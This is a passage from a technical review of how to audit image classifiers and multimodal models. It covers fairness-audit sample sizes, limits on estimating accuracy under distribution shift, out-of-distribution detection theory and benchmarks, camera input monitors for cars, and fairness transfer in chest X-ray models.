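*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, points out that the rule also works within subgroups. The limits there are much looser. If only 30 of the 300 people belong to one ethnic group, the rate for that group could be almost 10%.

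The limit applies only to the source tested, like any held-out result, and the tests must be independent. The biometric testing standard from the British standards body BSI (2006) lists the rule under "independent identically distributed comparisons", a condition that face matching easily breaks. Comparing 1,000 photographs with one another gives 499,500 comparisons but involves only 1,000 faces, and one blurred photograph can affect 999 of the results.

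### How many people a fairness audit needs

Detecting a difference between two groups takes more people than bounding one error rate. Suppose a model's true positive rate is 90% in group A and 85% in group B. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of reporting a gap where none exists, and wants an 80% chance of detecting this one. A standard approximation gives the number of people she needs in each group:

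n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 680

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The second bracket reflects how much the two measured rates vary from sample to sample. The denominator is the square of the gap, so detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many people. All 680 people must have the disease, because the true positive rate is calculated only from real cases. If one person in 20 has the disease, the auditor must find and diagnose about 13,600 people per group.

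Groups are rarely equal in size, and *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) addresses this complication. Adding people from the larger group helps only up to a point. In this example, the auditor would still need about 400 cases from group B, even with an unlimited number from group A.

Comparing combinations of groups requires many more cases. Two sexes, four age bands and six skin types make 48 subgroups, which need 32,640 cases at 680 each. There are 1,128 pairs of subgroups to compare, and at the 5% level about 56 would show a "significant" gap even if the model performed equally well on every subgroup. Dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons, a common and cautious correction, raises the requirement to about 2,100 cases per subgroup, or roughly 100,000 in all.

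Actual audits can fall far short of this. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of models that predict clinical risk, divided its patients into 78 subgroup cells. The median cell held 308 patients, and the smallest, for uninsured Black patients, held 30. Even if every patient in the median cell had been a real case, the cell would have held fewer than half the 680 cases in the example above.

No result from a very small subgroup can be conclusive. If a model rejects half of all applicants, it will reject all four people in a subgroup of four by chance one time in 16, so a subgroup of that size can never show discrimination at the 5% level. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates when this happens for different subgroup sizes and overall rejection rates. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) tested a related method by planting a gap of 15 percentage points in tabular data.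 The method certified the gap in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had five people, and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating a subgroup without a certified gap as unresolved, which seems right, since an audit of five people would almost always report "no significant gap" even if there were a gap of 15 points.

### Choosing queries, and the limits of choosing

These calculations fix the sample in advance, but an auditor can often use fewer queries by deciding during the audit when to stop or what to query next. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), the auditor submits one example at a time and stops once she has enough evidence to tell whether the gap is within an agreed tolerance. The method can use the model's decisions alone or, if the vendor provides them, confidence scores. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), which concerns text models,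 uses the scores received so far to calculate an interval for the gap and select the next queries. Both audits draw on a fixed pool of examples, so if the pool is unrepresentative, even a precise estimate would not describe the intended population.

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves that auditing several groups at once requires a minimum number of queries, however the auditor selects them. With fewer queries, every strategy has a substantial risk of producing a wrong result for some population and model. The minimum depends on how much error the auditor tolerates and how complex the possible models are. The auditor must also trust that the vendor answers her queries with the model it actually deploys. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) analyses how a dishonest vendor could exploit that trust.

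### Two worlds with identical images

An auditor may have thousands of films from a new hospital but no confirmed diagnoses to compare with the model's answers. For example, suppose a new version of the lung model flags any film with a certain shadow. At the training hospital, half the patients are ill, and the model flags 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy, so it is right for 80% of patients and flags 60% of films. At the new hospital it flags only 36% of films, and there are at least two possible reasons.

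One possibility is that films with the shadow have become less common, but the risk of disease is unchanged both for patients whose films show it and for those whose films don't. In that case, 75% of flagged patients are ill, 87.5% of unflagged patients are healthy, and the model is right for 83% of patients overall.

Alternatively, the disease has become rarer, while the films of ill patients and of healthy patients look the same as before. Then only 10% of patients are ill, and the model is right for 72% of all patients.

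The films and the model's outputs are identical in these two worlds, so any method that uses only the films must return the same estimate in both and be wrong in at least one. Such a method also can't determine whether the model is equally accurate for groups A and B. If one explanation is true of group A and the other of group B, the model is 11 points less accurate for group B, but the films would look the same if the same explanation were true of both groups and there were no gap.

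Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that estimating an arbitrary model's accuracy on new images is in general as hard as finding the best classifier for them. Even complete knowledge of the model, the labelled training distribution and the new images determines that accuracy only if it also determines P(y | x), the probability of each label for each new image. Anyone who knew these probabilities could use them to build the best possible classifier.

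The auditor may be able to estimate accuracy at the new hospital if she makes an assumption about the type of shift. Under covariate shift, P(y | x) stays the same, so she can take labelled films from the training hospital and weight each one by how much more or less common such films are at the new hospital. This works only if every kind of film at the new hospital also occurred in training, so it fails if a new scanner produces films unlike any of the old ones. She can also estimate accuracy if she assumes that only the class frequencies have changed, because she can then infer the new frequencies from the mix of images.

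In the lung example, however, these two assumptions give different answers, 83% and 72%, and we can't tell from the films which assumption is true. Garg and colleagues prove that no single method can be correct under both. They propose a practical estimator based on the model's confidence, but acknowledge that it too must fail under some shifts.

A small number of labels can settle whether the model's accuracy is 83% or 72%. If the auditor obtains confirmed diagnoses for 20 flagged patients, she should find about 15 ill in the first case and about five in the second.

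### How far a fairness gap can grow

An auditor who doesn't know how a new setting will differ may still be willing to put a limit on the difference. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, calculate how large a fairness gap could become within such a limit. For two groups, a simple form of their bound is

new gap ≤ old gap + L(A) × B(A) + L(B) × B(B)

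B(A) is the largest change that the auditor allows in group A's data, and L(A) is the fastest rate at which the gap can grow as those data change. The terms for group B are defined the same way. The bound covers the worst case within these limits, so the auditor doesn't have to predict what will cause the shift.

To use the bound, she needs values for L, which depend on the type of shift and the definition of fairness. Suppose only the disease rate within each group changes, and she measures demographic parity as the difference between the shares of each group that the model flags. L is then the group's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. For the lung model it is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, assuming the same rates in both groups. If the disease rate can change by up to 10 points in each group, the gap can grow by at most 12 points, which happens when the disease rate rises in one group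 and falls in the other.

The gap could grow by 18 points for a more accurate model, with true and false positive rates of 95% and 5%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and guaranteeing that fairness will transfer. For a diagnostic model, it looks more like a fault in demographic parity, which Makar and D'Amour also found to conflict with robustness. Equalised odds doesn't have this problem, because this type of shift doesn't change each group's true and false positive rates.

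Under covariate shift, the bound for demographic parity is

new gap ≤ old gap + √(β(A) × (1 − β(A)) × V(A)) + √(β(B) × (1 − β(B)) × V(B))

β is the share of a group that the model flagged in the old setting. To obtain V, the auditor divides each image's frequency in the new setting by its frequency in the old one and takes the variance of that ratio across the group's old images. If nothing has changed, every ratio is 1 and V is zero. If V is 0.04 and the model flags half of a group, that group can add 10 points to the gap. If the model flags only 5%, the group can add about four.

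The result is less helpful for differences in true positive rate, because the auditor first needs lower and upper limits on each group's rate in the new setting, and those limits are hard to find. For example, if group A's rate will be between 85% and 92% and group B's between 78% and 90%, the gap can't exceed 14 percentage points.

All of these bounds are difficult to apply to images. The auditor must know which type of shift to expect, and the two-worlds argument implies that she may not be able to learn this from unlabelled images alone. She also needs to know which group each person belongs to, and she needs a justified limit on the change in each group. V is especially hard to estimate for photographs made up of 150,000 numbers, and it has no finite value if a new scanner produces images that never occurred before.

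Chen and colleagues tested the bounds on about 1.6 million US census records, using models that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year and comparing men with women. Differences between states looked more like covariate shift, and changes from 2014 to 2018 looked more like a shift in class frequencies, though neither assumption held exactly. For the changes over time, the bound on demographic parity was higher than the actual increase in the gap but of the same order of magnitude. Between states, it was useful only for some decision thresholds. Each record had only ten features, so the results are weak evidence about images. The two bounds also can't simply be added when both types of shift occur, as they often do between hospitals.

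### When unfamiliar images are detectable

A model that could recognise images unlike its training data could warn its users that such guarantees no longer apply. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask whether any algorithm can learn to do this from familiar images alone. The detector's overall error is

error = (1 − α) × error on familiar images + α × error on unfamiliar images

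where α is the unknown share of unfamiliar images that it will meet in use. Detection is learnable for a family of possible settings if some algorithm, as its training set grows, approaches the lowest error available to its type of detector in every one of those settings.

If the family includes every possible setting, detection is not learnable, because some images could be either familiar or unfamiliar. Suppose a street camera's training images include bicycles but no electric scooters. In use, 20% of the bicycle images and 50% of the scooter images are too blurred to tell apart. If scooters make up 10% of the images, a detector that rejects the blurred ones is wrong on 18% of all images, and one that accepts them is wrong on 5%. If scooters make up half the images, rejecting gives an error of 10% and accepting gives 25%. The better choice depends on α, here the share of scooter images,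 which can't be estimated from bicycle images alone, however many there are.

AUC, a common measure of detectors, doesn't depend on α. It is the probability that the detector rates a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. Fang and colleagues prove similar impossibility results for AUC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version of the work, so switching to AUC doesn't solve the problem.

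Detection remains difficult even without ambiguous images, because a finite training set leaves gaps between its examples. An image that falls in a gap might be an unusual bicycle or something new. For the neural networks that Fang and colleagues consider, detection without overlap is learnable across all such settings only if the number of possible images is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number of possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 360,000 digits, so the result offers little practical reassurance.

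In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reach more positive conclusions by changing the definition of learnability. They place no restriction on the type of detector and let the number of training images needed vary between settings. They still find that a lack of overlap between in-distribution and OOD data is not enough, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues, but several further assumptions make detection possible.

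| Assumption about the images | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Only finitely many possible training distributions, in a bounded image space | Yes, if and only if for each one a single detector can do nearly as well as possible on the familiar images and on every possible kind of unfamiliar image |
| Familiar and unfamiliar images never overlap | Not in general, even under Garov and Chaudhuri's looser definition |
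| A minimum distance separates them | Yes under the looser definition; one training-set size is enough for every setting if the familiar images also occupy a region of limited width |
| No overlap, and the frequencies of either the familiar or the unfamiliar images vary smoothly | Yes, on the same terms as for a minimum distance |

Fang and colleagues connect the minimum distance assumption, the easiest to picture, with "far" detection tasks, where the new images differ from the training images in both subject and style. An example is showing handwritten digits to a model trained on photographs of objects. They warn that "near" tasks, with similar subjects or styles, may not be learnable. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because benchmark datasets happen to have such helpful properties.

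In the open world, nobody can confirm the assumption beforehand because it concerns objects that have not yet appeared. Distance also depends on how the model represents images. If a network represents little about a film except the scanner mark, a film that has the mark but shows an unknown disease could be close to the familiar films.

### What internal access adds

An auditor with a copy of the weights can run the model as often as she likes. If the copy matches the deployed model, the vendor can't give her special answers. She may also find faults that sampling would miss. Three million answers without an error don't rule out a failure rate of one in a million, and those rare failures could all have the same cause, such as a badge that makes the system flag anyone who wears it. In a large network, though, neither explanation methods nor a search through the internal features is guaranteed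 to find such a fault.

Someone with access to a model's internals can also measure distances between images as the network represents them. Many detectors of unfamiliar images rely on these distances, but internal access doesn't guarantee that the network will represent the next new object as far from the familiar ones.

The weights also don't contain any diagnoses from the new hospital. Garg and colleagues' impossibility result already assumes that the auditor has the model, so inspecting the weights doesn't get around it. Comparing true positive rates as above still requires about 680 real cases per group. Access to the training data would help more with some of these calculations, because reweighting needs labelled training images and V depends on how common each kind of image was before. But even with both the weights and the training films, the auditor would need diagnoses from the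 new hospital to tell whether the lung model is right for 83% or 72% of patients there.

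## Benchmark experiments on accuracy under shift and on unfamiliar objects

The auditor of the lung model had films from the new hospital but no diagnoses. A benchmark for distribution shift includes the correct labels, so researchers can compare a model's accuracy on images from its training source and from another source. They can also test detectors of unfamiliar images and methods that estimate accuracy without labels.

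### Early benchmarks and accuracy "on the line"

Researchers have built many of these benchmarks around ImageNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) made ImageNet-C by adding noise, blur, weather effects and compression to its test photographs at five intensities. Recht and colleagues (2019) released ImageNetV2, which contains new photographs collected by almost the same procedure as the originals. Models were less accurate on the new photographs, although the researchers had not intended to introduce a shift.

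The WILDS benchmark (Koh and colleagues, 2021) covers shifts that arise in practice. In its Camelyon17 task, a model learns to recognise tumours in tissue slides from three hospitals and is then tested on slides from a fourth. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025), standard networks trained on this task fell from 95.2% accuracy at the familiar hospitals to 78.3% at the new one.

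Miller and colleagues (2021) plotted many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data, and the points often lay close to a line. Models that do better on the ordinary test therefore tend to do better after the shift too. Taori and colleagues (2020) had already proposed measuring how far a model rises above this trend:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy that the trend predicts from in-distribution accuracy

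If models that score 80% on familiar images usually score 65% on the new ones, a model that scores 80% and 70% has an effective robustness of five points. Unlike the plain drop in accuracy, this measure doesn't give a model a better score for doing badly on both sets of images. Models can depart from the trend, though, as D'Amour and colleagues' copies of ResNet-50 did on pixelated images.

Li, Kumar and Pathak looked for a training method that would put models above the line without extra data. An ordinary classifier learns P(y | x), the probability of each label given the image, and can do this well on the training data by relying on a few shortcuts. A generative classifier learns P(x | y), what the images of each class look like, and picks the label with the highest P(x | y) × P(y). Their generative classifiers add noise to a test image, try to remove it under each possible label, and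 choose the label that leaves the smallest error. Such a model has to account for the whole image, so it can't stop learning once it has found a shortcut.

On Camelyon17, the generative classifier reached 98.3% accuracy at the familiar hospitals and 90.8% at the new one. On Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird, its lowest accuracy for any combination of bird and background was 79.4%, compared with 32.2% for standard training. But it clearly beat the usual trend between accuracy on familiar and shifted data on only one of the four image tasks, which was identifying hair colour in face photographs. Results on Camelyon17 were too noisy to tell, and on the other two tasks it did better on both familiar and shifted data, as the trend predicts. The classifier also needs several passes through the network for every label, which would be slow with 1,000 classes.

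### LAION-C: distortions that web images don't contain

A network trained only on clean ImageNet photographs has had little exposure to the blur and noise in ImageNet-C. Newer models are trained on hundreds of millions or billions of web images, many of them blurred, snowy or badly compressed. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, an open collection of captioned web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar pictures. A newer model's high score on ImageNet-C could therefore mean that it works well under new conditions, or only that its training data included these conditions.

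LAION-C applies six distortions, each at five intensities, to ImageNet photographs sorted into 16 broad classes such as bird, boat and chair, for a total of more than 130,000 images. The distortions are too artificial to be common on the web. By a standard measure of the distance between image collections, LAION-C is about 70 units from LAION, while ImageNet-C is about 40 units from it.

For comparison, 19 students each classified 600 distorted images in a darkened laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, had 2 seconds to answer, and earned a bonus for high accuracy. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five intensities. Random guessing would be correct about 6% of the time.

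| Distortion | ResNet-50 | EVA-G | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic: patches of other photographs, matched by colour, replace each tile | 28.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 50.8 | 58.0 |
| Vertical lines: short bent strokes redraw the picture | 18.8 | 53.6 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 43.6 | 55.3 |
| Glitched: regions slide sideways and the colours separate | 20.8 | 70.8 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 71.0 | 78.7 |
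| Luminance checkerboard: alternate squares become brighter or darker | 23.4 | 97.2 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 53.1 | 63.4 |
| Geometric shapes: 150 to 1,000 shapes cover the image | 21.2 | 81.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 34.3 | 40.4 |
| Stickers: 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs cover it | 7.0 | 53.4 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 29.1 | 35.7 |
| Average | 19.9 | 67.5 | 54.1 | 50.2 | 47.0 | 55.2 |

EVA-G, a large network pre-trained on a broad collection of images, had the highest average of the models listed. It beats ResNet-50 by only nine points on ordinary ImageNet photographs (89.8% against 81.2%), but by 48 points on LAION-C. It also beats the best human average by 12 points, although people were far ahead in results from a few years earlier. The human average combines different people because each participant saw only two of the distortions.

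EVA-G's lead over people comes entirely from the checkerboard, the shapes and the stickers, and its methods may not be ones we would want to trust. The stickers hide between 66% and 92% of the object, and Li, Klein and colleagues suspect that models identify some of these objects from whatever background remains. A model that recognises a hidden boat by the water around it would score well here and fail on a boat in a car park. They also measured whether models and people make mistakes on the same images:

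κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. The score is 1 for identical patterns of mistakes and 0 for unrelated ones, and the models scored between roughly 0 and 0.45. High accuracy under distortion therefore doesn't mean that a model sees as people do, or that it no longer relies on shortcuts.

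To check that the distorted images still contained enough information, the researchers trained one large network on the distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on mosaics and from 51% to 94% on vertical lines. The experiment also shows how much less useful a benchmark is for testing robustness to shift once its images enter the training data.

### How multimodal models fare

In multimodal models newer than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which date from 2024, how much an image change lowers accuracy has little to do with how bad the image looks. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families on 133 kinds and strengths of image change. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, a severe loss of brightness lowered the accuracy of nine of the models by 1.6 points on average, while a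 slight blur like frosted glass lowered it by 8.1. Resampling and elastic distortion lowered accuracy the most, by up to 34 points. Turning the image upside down lowered it more than 39 of the 42 graded changes did at their highest strength.

Asking the same questions without images shows how much a score depends on them. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 88.4% on MMBench with the images and about 40% without. On MMMU-Pro, a set of harder academic questions, it scored 31.5% with the images and about 24% without. Because the images added only about seven points on MMMU-Pro, altering them barely affected the score, and a buyer could mistake that stability for robustness.

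Multimodal models can also classify images, but their accuracy depends heavily on how researchers convert the models' free-text answers into allowed labels. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, gave models all 1,000 ImageNet class names and matched any answer outside the list to the nearest name. They also had people relabel 31,250 of the test images.

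| Model | Original labels | Corrected labels | Images whose single correct label differs from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 76.4% | 82.4% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 68.7% | 76.7% | 37.9% |
| EVA-02, trained on ImageNet labels | 90.1% | 90.0% | 26.8% |

The figures for Qwen3-VL come from a variant in which it named the object freely. Correcting the labels cut EVA-02's lead over GPT-4o from about 14 points to 8. Where the original label was wrong, the model trained on ImageNet's labels did worst. Part of its advantage on the standard test therefore comes from having learned ImageNet's mistakes, which doesn't help on other data. Multiple-choice tests, a common alternative, overstate models' ability. Replacing random wrong options with easily confused ones lowered accuracy by 10 to 15 points.

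The most recent scores are for tasks that people find easy. For *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked students in October 2025 for questions that leading chatbots got wrong, and kept 235. On the 43 questions that combine an image with text, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 66.9% correctly, GPT-5.5 58.7% and GPT-5.4 58.1%. The best open model, Qwen3.5-122B, reached 48.8%. The strongest model got only 57% of the counting questions right.

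The test's standard errors exceed six points, so it can't rank the leading models. It also has no human baseline, and it collects known weaknesses rather than representing a measured distribution shift. Progress between model versions is easier to see, since GPT-5 scored 37.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.0%. Some of that rise may come from choosing test questions that older models had failed. The developers have since released newer models.

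### Does scale solve robustness?

An optimistic reading of these results is that larger models and more varied training images will solve the problem, because eventually almost nothing will be out-of-distribution. Li, Kumar and Pathak concede that, before their own method, widening the training data was the only approach that had made significant progress. Results on LAION-C also provide some support for this view. A small vision transformer trained on LAION scored 36.4%, and a much larger one trained on the same sources scored 57.3%, though the larger one also divides images into finer patches. Neither model's training data contained LAION-C's distortions in any quantity, so exposure to them alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

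Size has had less effect on multimodal models. On MMBench, the largest drop from any image change was 26 points for Qwen3-VL with 4 billion weights, 30 points with 8 billion and 29 points with 30 billion, though the largest version uses only about 3 billion weights at a time. Saxena and colleagues conclude that robustness doesn't follow from the number of weights, and that each model family has its own weak points. On the image questions in Blind-Spots-Bench, Qwen3.5 models with 35, 122 and 397 billion weights scored within two points of one another.

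The two sides are partly talking about different things. More varied images improve accuracy under the conditions they include, which helps a hospital or a carmaker whether or not it counts as generalisation. But in the open world, the conditions that matter most may be too rare to appear in any collection, and success under the included conditions is weak evidence of success under those. The evidence supports the claim that scale has improved accuracy under many shifts, but not that it has solved the problem. Models still have particular trouble recognising when an object belongs to none of their classes.

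### Detecting unfamiliar objects

The simplest detector uses the model's own confidence. A classifier computes a raw score z for each class and converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one, a step called softmax. The maximum softmax probability is

confidence(x) = max over c of exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_j)

and the detector rejects any image for which it is too low. The energy score uses the raw scores directly:

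energy score(x) = log Σ exp(z_j)

(Papers often define energy with the opposite sign.) Suppose a two-class model gives one image raw scores of 2 and 0, and another 12 and 10. Softmax gives 88% confidence for both, because it depends only on the difference between the scores. The energy scores are about 2.1 and 12.1, so this detector treats the first image as much less familiar. The energy score can't be computed from the probabilities alone.

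Another family of detectors measures distance inside the network. Just before the final layer, the network represents each image as a list of numbers f, its features. From the training images a developer can compute the average features μ_c of each class and a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

distance(x) = min over c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

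The inverse matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where familiar images vary little. This method needs the model's internal features and either the training images or statistics computed from them.

Researchers report two measures of how well a detector separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The first, AUROC, which Fang and colleagues analysed under the name AUC, is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing. The second, the false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95), is the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. At that threshold, the other 5% of familiar images set off false alarms, so a camera recording familiar scenes at 30 frames a second would produce 90 false alarms a minute if the detector judged each frame separately.

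No score performs best on every kind of image. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports results for ResNet-50 on images far from ImageNet's classes. Averaged over three collections, FPR95 was 51% for maximum softmax probability, 38% for energy and 63% for Mahalanobis distance. On pictures of textures, however, Mahalanobis distance had the lowest FPR95 of the three, at 43%.

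Unfamiliar objects are harder to detect when they resemble the known classes, as the theory of "near" and "far" detection suggests. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses a model that matches images with words. Its detector compares an image with the known class names and a list of other words, and rejects the image if the other words fit too well. It wrongly accepted 18% of texture pictures and 61% of the images in NINCO, whose objects are closer to ImageNet's classes.

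*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) draws even harder examples from ImageNet's own test set. Earlier benchmarks took their unfamiliar objects from other collections, so a detector might have responded to a difference in photographic style instead of the new object. This benchmark uses 655 mislabelled ImageNet images that show none of the 1,000 classes, such as an aquarium fish labelled as an electric ray. No combination of model and detector brought FPR95 below 51%. Among classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels, the best result was 64%, from DINOv3-7B, a network with seven billion weights. ResNet-50 reached 80%, so the vastly larger network lowered the rate by only 16 percentage points.

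Human annotators also struggled, failing to settle on a label for 980 of the 2,597 doubtful images they examined using reverse image search and a multimodal model. Familiar and unfamiliar images seem to overlap somewhat in practice, and such overlap makes detection unlearnable in theory.

### Monitoring a car's camera

A monitor for a car has to assess a whole street scene. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors that use the driving network's outputs or internals with a separate monitor that uses only the camera image. The separate monitor passes each image through a general vision model and estimates how common its features are among the driving network's training images, which came from Cityscapes, a collection of clear-weather street scenes. Each cell below gives AUROC, then FPR95.

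| Detector | Real obstacles on the road | Objects inserted by an image generator | Dense artificial fog | Artificial rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.50, 97% | 0.50, 97% | 0.49, 99% | 0.50, 99% |
| Distance to the nearest training images | 0.68, 78% | 0.49, 91% | 0.57, 88% | 0.42, 94% |
| GradNorm (size of the network's gradients) | 0.80, 43% | 0.45, 94% | 0.98, 6% | 0.99, 0% |
| Separate monitor, trained on ImageNet | 0.86, 44% | 0.91, 53% | 0.92, 35% | 0.99, 5% |
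| Separate monitor, Grounding DINO | 0.95, 16% | 0.99, 2% | 1.00, 0% | 1.00, 2% |

The energy score was the best of the three basic methods on ResNet-50's far images, but it did no better than chance here. Grounding DINO, a model trained to find objects that a text describes, did far better. The ImageNet-trained monitor in the table has the same architecture as Grounding DINO but did worse on new objects, which suggests that broader training also helps with detection.

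These figures probably overstate how well the best combination performs, because the researchers chose it for this comparison after seeing the results. It also had more trouble with subtler conditions, accepting 36% of images with light artificial fog and 35% of those taken in real rain.

An alarm also doesn't show whether the car's driving network will make a mistake. At the 95% threshold, the monitor rejected essentially every image from a collection of Indian streets. A car trained on Cityscapes would have sounded the alarm all the time there, although its network still got much of each scene right. The monitor's score contains some information about errors, but when Keser and colleagues used it to discard the least familiar three-quarters of the Indian images, the overlap between predicted and true regions rose only from 43.6 to 49.4 on a scale of 100.

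### Estimating accuracy without labels

A driver or a hospital may care more about how often a model is right on new images than about whether the images are new. One way to estimate that accuracy is to compare models with each other. Baek and colleagues (2022) found that when networks' accuracy on shifted data is linearly related to their accuracy on familiar data, the rate at which pairs of networks agree follows nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a researcher can fit the line to agreement rates and use it to estimate a model's accuracy on the shifted data. For example, if pairs that agree on 90% of familiar images agree on 75% of new ones, and pairs that agree on 80% agree on 60%, then a model with 86% accuracy on familiar images should have about 69% on the new ones, ignoring the method's rescaling of the axes.

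The method can fail if the models share a shortcut. Ten models that all follow the scanner mark would agree on every film in every hospital. They would be right half the time where the mark appears at random, but their perfect agreement would suggest that nothing had changed.

Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, try to predict such failures from the cues that each model relies on. They tested 40 open multimodal models on questions of the form "is there a cup?". A cue such as a kitchen scene can suggest that a cup is present when it isn't. Each model gets a score, and the lowest wins:

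predicted error = error on familiar questions + Σ reliance on cue × share of new questions on which that cue misleads

To measure reliance, they edit familiar photographs so that the cue points to the wrong answer, for instance by erasing the cup and leaving the kitchen. They then subtract the model's error on a matched control question, which asks about an unrelated absent object. A separate detector estimates how often the cue misleads in the new images. Because the detector makes mistakes, they correct its count:

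share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

If a detector flags 38% of questions, correctly flags 80% of the misleading ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, the corrected estimate is that 40% of the questions are misleading. No candidate model has to run on the new images.

The researchers compared the method with picking the model that did best on familiar questions, in tests whose choices they had fixed in advance. On new images from two collections, OpenImages and Objects365, where 80% of the questions were misleading, the model chosen by the method had an error rate of 18.8%, compared with 30.4% for the model that did best on familiar questions. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the method brought no clear gain on a third collection, COCO, because nearly all the models answered the misleading questions correctly. The method also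 failed to pick the best model when the misleading cue was a handwritten sticker.

Confidence-based estimators failed badly when an image had text pasted on it saying that a visible object was absent. Misled models' confidence still averaged 86%, compared with 94% on clean images. The model selected using Garg and colleagues' confidence-based estimator could then have an error more than 40 points higher than the best model's. Their impossibility result predicts this kind of failure for some shifts.

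The detector in the cue-based method still needs 650 to 1,200 labelled examples from the new source. Measuring each model's accuracy directly works about as well with 650 labels on OpenImages and Objects365, and better with only 100 on COCO. The method's advantage is that one labelled set serves many mixes of questions. Its scores are often several times too high as estimates of error, so they are useful for ranking models but not for deciding whether any is safe to use.

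### What a closed system rules out

Most of these methods assume access that commercial services don't offer.

| Method | What it needs from the model | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | A probability for each class | Familiar images, to set the threshold |
| Energy score | Raw scores before softmax | Familiar images, to set the threshold |
| Feature distance | Internal features | Training images or their statistics |
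| Separate monitor | Nothing | The model's training images |
| Agreement between models | Final answers | Several models, and labelled familiar images |
| Reliance on cues | Answers to edited images | A list of suspected cues, and labelled images from both sources |

The first three methods don't work with a service that returns only a label or a sentence. A general multimodal model may have no fixed list of classes to compute a probability over, and the confidence it states in words is just another output. The separate monitor avoids this problem, and Keser and colleagues recommend it for driving networks whose owners keep them secret. But an outsider would still need the network's training images, because the monitor compares camera images with them.

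When a model's training data are undisclosed, it is also uncertain what a robustness test has measured. Li, Klein and colleagues could compare LAION-C with LAION because LAION is public. They could not do the same for GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, and nobody outside OpenAI and Google can tell how unfamiliar the distortions were to those models. LAION-C is now public, so the next closed model may have trained on similar images. Such training raised accuracy on the vertical-lines distortion by more than 40 points.

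Sometimes outsiders can't run the test. Kisel and colleagues used GPT-4o instead of the newer GPT-5 because continuing problems with the service's interface made GPT-5 hard to evaluate reliably. When the interface works, outsiders can edit an image and see whether the answer changes, as Mohammad and Younis did, but they have to guess which cue to edit.

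## Experiments on whether fairness survives a change of setting

Benchmarks for distribution shift mostly report average accuracy, which can stay high at a new hospital even if the model does much worse there for one group of patients. To test whether a model stays fair, researchers must train it in one place, test it in another, and know every patient's correct diagnosis and group. Public collections of medical images come closest to meeting these requirements, so the experiments below use them, although gaps between groups matter just as much in face recognition.

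### Thousands of chest X-ray models

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, one for each combination of four tasks, four patient attributes, six training algorithms, 12 settings of the training procedure and three random seeds. Three of the tasks were to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or a collapsed lung. The fourth was to recognise X-rays with no abnormality, labelled "no finding". The attributes were age, race, sex, and race and sex combined.

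The five collections used for testing elsewhere came from California, Maryland (two), Spain and Vietnam. They differ from the Boston films in many ways at once. For example, 40% of the Boston films are labelled "No finding", compared with 10% of the Californian ones, and patients under 18 account for 22% of the Vietnamese collection and none of the Boston one.

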